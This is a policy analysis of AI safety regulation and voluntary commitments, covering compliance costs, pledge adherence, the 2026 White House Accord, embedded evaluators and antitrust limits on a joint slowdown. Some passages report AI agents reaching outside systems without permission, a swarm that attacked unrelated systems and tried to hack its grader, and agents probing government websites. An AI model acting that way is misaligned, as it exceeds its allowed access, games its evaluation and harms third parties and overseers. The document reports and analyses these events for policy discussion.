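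The closest thing to an estimate of the work needed to comply with the RAISE Act comes from a critic. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate the hours required from the text of the bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $395 an hour, an expensive contractor's rate, the highest figure comes to about $1.1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million limit. The bill he tested also required outside audits, which the final law does not, and the estimate may not include the auditors' fees.

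Asking a language model is a weak method, but official estimates have problems too. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examined a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade associations called the estimate far too low, and one technology executive predicted a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

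Rinehart put the same question to three language models and got estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He concluded that officials tend to underestimate such burdens, although one of the three estimates was below the official figure. He also cites a 2018 federal review that found large errors in both directions, including one estimate more than 12 million hours too high.

The most detailed figures are for Europe. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of extra internal tests, outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality-management system. It used public data, interviews with experts and the costs of similar work in industries such as car-making. For internal tests on a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed that five more people would work for three months on San Francisco salaries. The total compliance cost for that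 model was about €0.8 million, or 1.34 per cent of the investment needed to build it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it was about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent.

These figures support one part of the moat charge, because using 100 times as much computation raised compliance costs by only about 70 per cent, leaving the smaller model with a much heavier burden in proportion to its size. But even for that model, compliance came to only close to 1 per cent of the full price of buying a computing cluster. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its choice of that comparison makes compliance costs look small. If a developer rented the computers instead, and a training run at 10²⁶ operations cost $80 million, compliance would add about 2 per cent. The estimate also concerns a draft from June 2023, not the final Act, though the Future Society chose that draft because it was the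 strictest under consideration.

Some estimates are much higher in percentage terms. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. If both figures described the same project, it would have cost only about €2.4 million to develop, so we can learn little from them about frontier models. They are more relevant to a small company making, for example, medical or hiring software. The European Commission describes changes that extend some relief for small companies, such as simpler technical documents, to slightly larger ones.

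### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best-studied technology rule that hurt small companies is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. It restricts what organisations of any size may do with personal data.

*Privacy and Market Concentration*, a 2023 study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined how the GDPR affected the companies that supply websites with tools for advertising, measuring audiences and similar tasks. It recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard measure of concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. Across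 all suppliers, both changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found a larger effect on apps. In their 2022 working paper, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones halved in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and why developers launch them, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. They did not count any benefit from better privacy. Both studies rely heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law, so other changes at the time could explain part of the effect.

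The GDPR is only loosely comparable to AI safety laws. Many apps come from one person or a tiny firm, for whom a few weeks of legal work can cost more than the app earns. SB 53 exempts such developers because they fall below its thresholds for both computation and revenue. The GDPR also limited the use of data that many of these businesses depended on, so even a company that could afford the paperwork might have lost its source of income.

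Johnson and his colleagues do show that a moat can form in a way that compliance costs would not reflect. The websites, which were the suppliers' customers, dropped the smaller suppliers. A hospital or bank that feared legal trouble might likewise choose a well-known AI company over a start-up, even if the start-up had complied with every rule. This is more likely when the law makes customers answerable for the systems they use, which SB 53 does not do.

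The privacy studies are therefore a better guide to broad laws on how businesses use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one such proposal in Texas, HB 1709, which would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that affect decisions such as hiring or lending. Rinehart reports that California's consumer privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, whereas the Commerce Department expected at most 15 to report on advanced models. Howard and others who fear a moat would rather regulate uses than models, but regulating uses can put far more small companies under the law.

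### Chips, money and open models

Compliance is a minor cost for a company that wants to train a frontier model. The Future Society put the investment behind GPT-4 at €457 million, including €289 million for specialised chips, €124 million for other hardware and €41 million for staff. The chips cost about 280 times as much as The Future Society's estimate for compliance. The total excludes training data, another advantage for companies that have many users or can pay publishers.

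Training runs have also become far more expensive, even excluding the cost of buying a cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses Epoch AI's estimates of $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. A rule that cost $5 million to follow would have been prohibitive for GPT-2, but would have added only about 12 per cent to the cost of training GPT-4. Training costs kept most companies away from the frontier before any safety law existed.

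Yet the companies that can afford to follow are close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, put the gap at about four months in September. It found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on one index and cost 60 per cent as much.

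Customers are using these models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. In Salop and Scheffman's model, this means customers have an alternative, which makes it harder for a frontier developer to pass on its own compliance costs or to profit from those of a rival.

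The narrow gap suggests that delay would matter more than paperwork. A developer that is 93 days behind could absorb a $5 million bill, but a three-month wait for approval would roughly double its lag if the leaders did not have to wait as well. The gap does not show that small companies can reach the frontier, since Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. It is also weak evidence about the effect of stricter rules, because the present ones barely apply to open models.

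A rule against publishing weights would do even more damage, because it would take away the open models that many start-ups build on. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

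## Do companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

If safety promises are mainly cover, we would expect companies to drop them once they become expensive. This prediction is easier to check than whether a rule has kept start-ups out of the market, because the promises are in writing and some are more than three years old.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding unreleased model weights against theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. They were meant as a stand-in until regulation covered the same issues, yet OpenAI cited them in its letter against SB 1047, a year after it signed them.

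In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three questions about a company's cybersecurity for the weights, its programme for detecting insider threats, and its limits on staff access. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

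OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77 per cent and Apple, in last place, 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only the 17 per cent in its abstract fits the individual scores.) Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. This is a serious weakness if the scores reflect what companies do, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's other safeguards.

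But the scores measure public disclosure. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and describing their defences in detail may help thieves. A company that scored zero showed nothing publicly, but may still have guarded its weights well. Wang and colleagues answer that, for each of the three security conditions, at least one company showed publicly that it met it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

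Some of the scores are too generous. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, largely because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. So the overall average of 53 per cent does not show that companies kept that share of their promises.

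It is also hard to tell whether the pledges changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored an average of 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. Companies that signed in the first round also did better than those in the second, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the pledges, and a company can score well without changing what it does. The researchers recommend that companies report what they have done to fulfil a commitment, perhaps six months after making it, which would help to show whether it made a difference.

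### Seoul and the late report on Gemini

The pledges companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

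About a dozen companies published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues gave them the low marks described earlier. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

Google published its framework on time but was late with a report on an important model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later, but critics said it contained little about dangerous abilities. Google said the March release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

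Google had a technical defence, since the Seoul text set a deadline for frameworks but not for reports on individual models. But anyone with a Google account could use the "experimental" model within days. A safety report is most useful before people start using a model, so the promise to publish one is weak if a company can postpone the report by calling the release experimental.

Later independent ratings have also been low. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had called for a pause in training the largest models, published an expert panel's grades for eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute wants stricter rules, and a harsh panel could give any company low grades, but the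 same three companies also ranked highest in Wang and colleagues' scores. Both assessments relied heavily on published documents, so they may partly measure how much each company publishes.

### How companies rewrote their own rules

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Three frontier developers made important changes in 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Old rule | New rule | Reason the company gave |
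|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | No list of banned uses, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law | Countries are competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should win |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Would release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The rival's release would already have raised the danger, and would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve |
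| Anthropic, February 2026 | Would pause training if its safety measures could not keep up | Would delay only if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant; publishes safety goals and regular risk reports | If one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace |

OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them, at a time when a competitor was taking its customers.

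All three companies gave competition as a reason, and the argument has some merit. If a careless developer already offers a dangerous ability, a careful one may protect nobody by withholding it from its own customers. But when several companies reason this way, one reckless release can loosen the rules at all of them, which is nearly the opposite of a race to the top. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's more effective safeguard works against this loosening, but only when the safeguard costs about the same.

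The timing of Anthropic's change supports the critics. The pledge to pause required nothing of the company while its models were clearly not dangerous enough to trigger it. Anthropic dropped the pledge just when its tests could no longer rule out some of the dangers.

But the old policy did sometimes burden the company. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model required them. Four months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block releases by Anthropic and its rivals. A company that only wanted to be free of its promise would have had no reason to do that. The episode is better evidence that a company cannot keep a unilateral promise while racing its rivals than that Anthropic never meant to keep its own.

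### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A company may publish all the safety results it promised and still give a false impression if the tests mainly measure how capable its model is. In 2024, Ren and colleagues investigated how often benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, have this problem.

They collected the scores of dozens of models on tests of general ability, such as knowledge and mathematics, and combined them into one capability score per model. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The usual formula, when no models tie, is:

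ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. On a benchmark with a correlation this high, a developer can expect a better safety score from a more capable model, even without doing any safety work.

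Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated closely with model capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Its correlation with capability was about 0.8.

In their results, the correlation between calibration and capability depended heavily on how calibration was measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only about 0.2 with capability. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, correlated almost perfectly with it.

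A weak model that always gives 50 per cent confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a strong model that always gives 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the weak model's Brier score is 0.25 and the strong model's is 0.09, where lower is better. A company that reported only the Brier score could present the strong model as more honest about its uncertainty, when it is only more accurate.

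Ren and colleagues did not accuse any company of doing this on purpose. A more truthful model is also better for its users, whatever the cause, but they objected to counting the improvement as progress in safety research. The study covered models that developers have long since replaced, and it is unclear whether scores on the same share of today's safety tests would rise with capability. Newer tests often give a model tools and a long task, and a more capable model may do worse on some of them because it has more ways to cause trouble.

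### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest large set of promises, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" but better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI.

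According to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised to:

1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
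3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls too;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but said they would take the steps anyway.

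The Accord contains no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. It also created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Accord avoids some of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 pledges and repeats others. It is easier to check whether a company has an outside auditor than whether it has "empowered" its trust and safety teams, as the 2023 pledges promised. But "robust" controls and "unintended" access are vague terms, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same duties as companies that mainly build models. The auditors report their findings to the board, and none of the four promises requires a company to publish them, so outsiders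 may find compliance with the Accord even harder to score than compliance with the 2023 pledges.

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047 and its annual audits, so their agreement to outside audits is still a real concession. But each company may choose its own auditor, and no public authority can punish it for a bad result. Their earlier objection was apparently to audits with legal consequences.

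The first promise also covers something several signatories had recently failed to do. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems without permission. On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives, to avoid delaying releases, had overruled staff who warned that model tests were poorly supervised (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Accord assigns an internal team to raise such warnings but does not specify that the team can delay a release.

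However, OpenAI had taken two expensive steps in the preceding week that no law required. It paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. These steps don't fit the idea that its safety talk is only for show. But OpenAI took them after its agents had broken into or probed government websites, and ignoring the problem would have been expensive too.

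#### Did the Accord displace a law?

The events of 29 September seem to fit the complaint that companies use pledges to hold off binding law. On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block by objecting. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill was one of two safety bills that Republican senators blocked this way that month.

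But the Accord probably did not cause the bill to fail. That morning, before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already reported that negotiations between the parties were stuck. Trump opposed new legislation anyway, and one senator's objection shows little about how the other 99 would have voted. Still, opponents of a law could now cite the Accord. David Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the agreement only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg used almost the same words as Amodei.

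Supporters of light regulation welcomed the document. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions open. But Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

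The Accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls, though no deadline requires the auditor to finish any work. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum standards for those controls. The wording on board committees is softer. The companies "will aim to have" them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

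LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The deadlines are still useful because journalists will be able to check most of them within weeks. The Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed in Britain at about the same time after talks that King Charles had started, are harder to check. The signatories promised, among other things, AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and it would be hard to prove that any company had broken that promise.

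### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. In his September essay, Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. They are to check whether it keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no such promise.

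Both companies acted quickly. In October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four may publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

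Karpf doubts that such people can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

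The best evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view is that METR has published criticism of AI companies' safety work, whereas Arthur Andersen did nothing comparable at Enron. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It tended to agree with the conclusion but thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling the danger out. In the same month, it published criticism of how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

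However, both reviews covered the companies' practices in the summer, before the new arrangements began. An evaluator that has worked inside a company for two years, and whose staff have friends there, may be less critical. Redactions are also a problem, because METR's poor opinion of Anthropic's monitoring depended partly on examples missing from the public version, and outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about them.

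Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a critical report does not oblige a company to do anything. It can embarrass the company, but embarrassment works only while customers, employees or legislators care. Public authorities could at least make the evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill. California took a step towards this in September, when Governor Newsom signed two bills that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. But certification does not determine who pays or chooses the evaluators, and those are Karpf's main worries.

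### When a promise becomes a legal claim

A voluntary promise can have legal force if a company uses it to win customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against deceptive practices without an AI law. It generally asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

Facebook is a precedent for legally enforcing a company's promises. In 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. The settlement put Facebook under a legal order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Eight years would be far too slow for a dangerous AI model, but the penalty was large enough for any company to notice.

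In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has not shown that any company deceived anyone. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

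Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, had argued for more aggressive enforcement of this kind before the inquiry became public. The Trump administration's position is less clear. Duball observed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Yet Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord.

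Precise promises carry the most legal risk. If a company says it will have an independent auditor by 31 December and does not, a court can establish that the statement was false. A claim to have "robust" controls is much harder to disprove. A lawyer who has read the FTC's subpoenas may therefore advise a company to promise less, or to state an aim instead of a deadline. A developer that publishes no safety claims faces the least risk under deception law, so enforcement could punish Anthropic and OpenAI for being more specific than their rivals.

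Transparency laws such as SB 53 reduce that danger because they take away the option of silence.

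## Safety pact or cartel? The 2026 plans to slow down together

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all pointed to competition when they loosened their own safety rules. A joint slowdown would take away that excuse. It would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, the kind antitrust law treats most harshly.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He called this pacing. One reason he gave was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident at OpenAI that alarmed him, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared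 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

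The plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which a company could adopt by itself. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei knew that the second step was legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

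Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

In his November essay, Amodei turned from an agreement among companies to a law. He set out five principles for it:

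1. developers assess the risks of their models;
2. they test the models and submit to audits;
3. they admit embedded evaluators;
4. a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would design its successors without people;
5. the law paces the frontier more generally.

Amodei still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions. States should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeys the federal law should still have to pay for harm it carelessly causes. Both conditions are evidence against the view that Amodei wants regulation to protect his company, since a company seeking protection would ask for preemption of state laws and immunity from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", agreed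 with both conditions.

### Why each company races

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or to slow down. If they make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion. Each company's payoff is its earnings minus its own expected loss from an AI catastrophe, which is $6 billion if both race, $4 billion if one does and $1 billion if neither does. The table shows the payoffs in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

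| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 9, 9 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B slows, A gets 10 by racing and 9 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 4 each, although each would get 9 if both slowed.

A promise to slow down doesn't solve this, because each company gains $1 billion by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. A penalty of more than $1 billion would solve it if an evaluator caught every violation. If the evaluator caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

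Now suppose that AI is perfectly safe. The companies make $4 billion each when they compete hard. If they agree to hold back new models, their customers have fewer good alternatives and pay each company $5 billion more, so each makes $9 billion. A company that breaks the agreement wins customers from the other and makes $10 billion, while the other makes $2 billion. This agreement is a cartel, but its payoffs are the same as those in the table.

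Cartels also need somebody to check compliance. In 2003 the European Commission found that AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had kept records and organised meetings for a cartel of chemical manufacturers. An independent evaluator can therefore show that companies are keeping an agreement, but not that the agreement is good for anyone else.

Telling a pact from a cartel requires looking at people outside the two companies. These figures, again invented and in billions of dollars, compare both companies slowing with both racing.

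| Effect on everyone else | Safety pact | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Less expected harm from AI | +50 | 0 |
| Benefits of AI arrive later | −20 | −20 |
| Higher prices | 0 | −10 |
| Total | +30 | −30 |

The companies gain $10 billion between them in both cases. The gain from the pact comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, which also benefits everyone else, while the gain from the cartel comes at their customers' expense.

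A real agreement might both reduce the danger and raise prices. With these figures for delay and prices, outsiders would benefit only if the expected harm fell by more than $30 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the slowdown would have to cut its probability by more than 0.3 percentage points. People who take Amodei's fears seriously will think that reduction easy to achieve. Those who doubt the danger, or doubt that the companies would use the time well, may expect a smaller one.

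### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, because scarcity also raises prices. A court could see a joint pause as a limit on output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

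The companies might do badly even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results, so a defendant cannot argue that competition itself is dangerous. A court that applied this rule strictly to the second table would count the higher prices and the delay but ignore the $50 billion of avoided harm.

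Felstead sees some room for a different result, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. The Supreme Court has also sometimes been less strict about limits on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because a sports league cannot exist without some shared rules, though it still struck the limit down.

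The legal risk of a slowdown depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, Felstead sees little legal risk, since there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause is the riskiest version. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The checks and penalties that would stop companies from cheating are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A company that lost in court would have to pay three times the damage.

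Judges have reason to distrust safety as a justification. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting it. If the accusation was true, their agreement made the public less safe, even though its official purpose was cleaner air.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

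Congress could exempt safety agreements from these rules. On 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's first essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would do this. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which foreign companies train their models on the outputs of American ones.

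The text covers far more than that. Companies could share information about security risks, and could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce such a risk. The listed risks include help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make those dangers substantially more likely. An agreement on pacing could probably qualify.

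Before slowing down, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need approval, and the public would not see the notice. If sued, the companies would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and for safety, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the action serving other purposes. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk from AI.

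The bill's exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts when companies share information, but the bill sets no such limit on agreements to slow down. Companies that secretly fixed prices would probably fail the test of exclusive purpose anyway. But a delay can raise prices without anyone discussing them, and the bill would not let the attorney general stop a sincere agreement merely because it cost customers too much.

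An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, was stricter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) required notice to the Federal Trade Commission as well, and withdrew the protection if either agency decided that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Congress could restore that clause without stopping companies from making genuine safety agreements.

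Google endorsed the July bill, as did Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which both want stricter rules for AI companies. This coalition fits the pattern Yandle described, though a good bill might attract the same supporters. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had for a time secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

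The companies' own requests met resistance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The "moat-digging" complaint doesn't quite fit the exemption itself, because an agreement to slow down puts no duty on newcomers, who could use the time to catch up. As Stigler noted about subsidies, easy profits attract new companies. A cartel therefore usually needs a moat as well, and the exemption would only let the companies form the cartel.

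Hanley and Rao, who called the industry's request a ruse, do not reject safety talks and offer a way to structure them until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Antitrust specialists less hostile to the companies also doubt that an exemption is necessary. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the opinions of unnamed experts the Chamber had consulted, almost none of whom wanted Congress to write an exemption. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers do not measure opinion in the profession.

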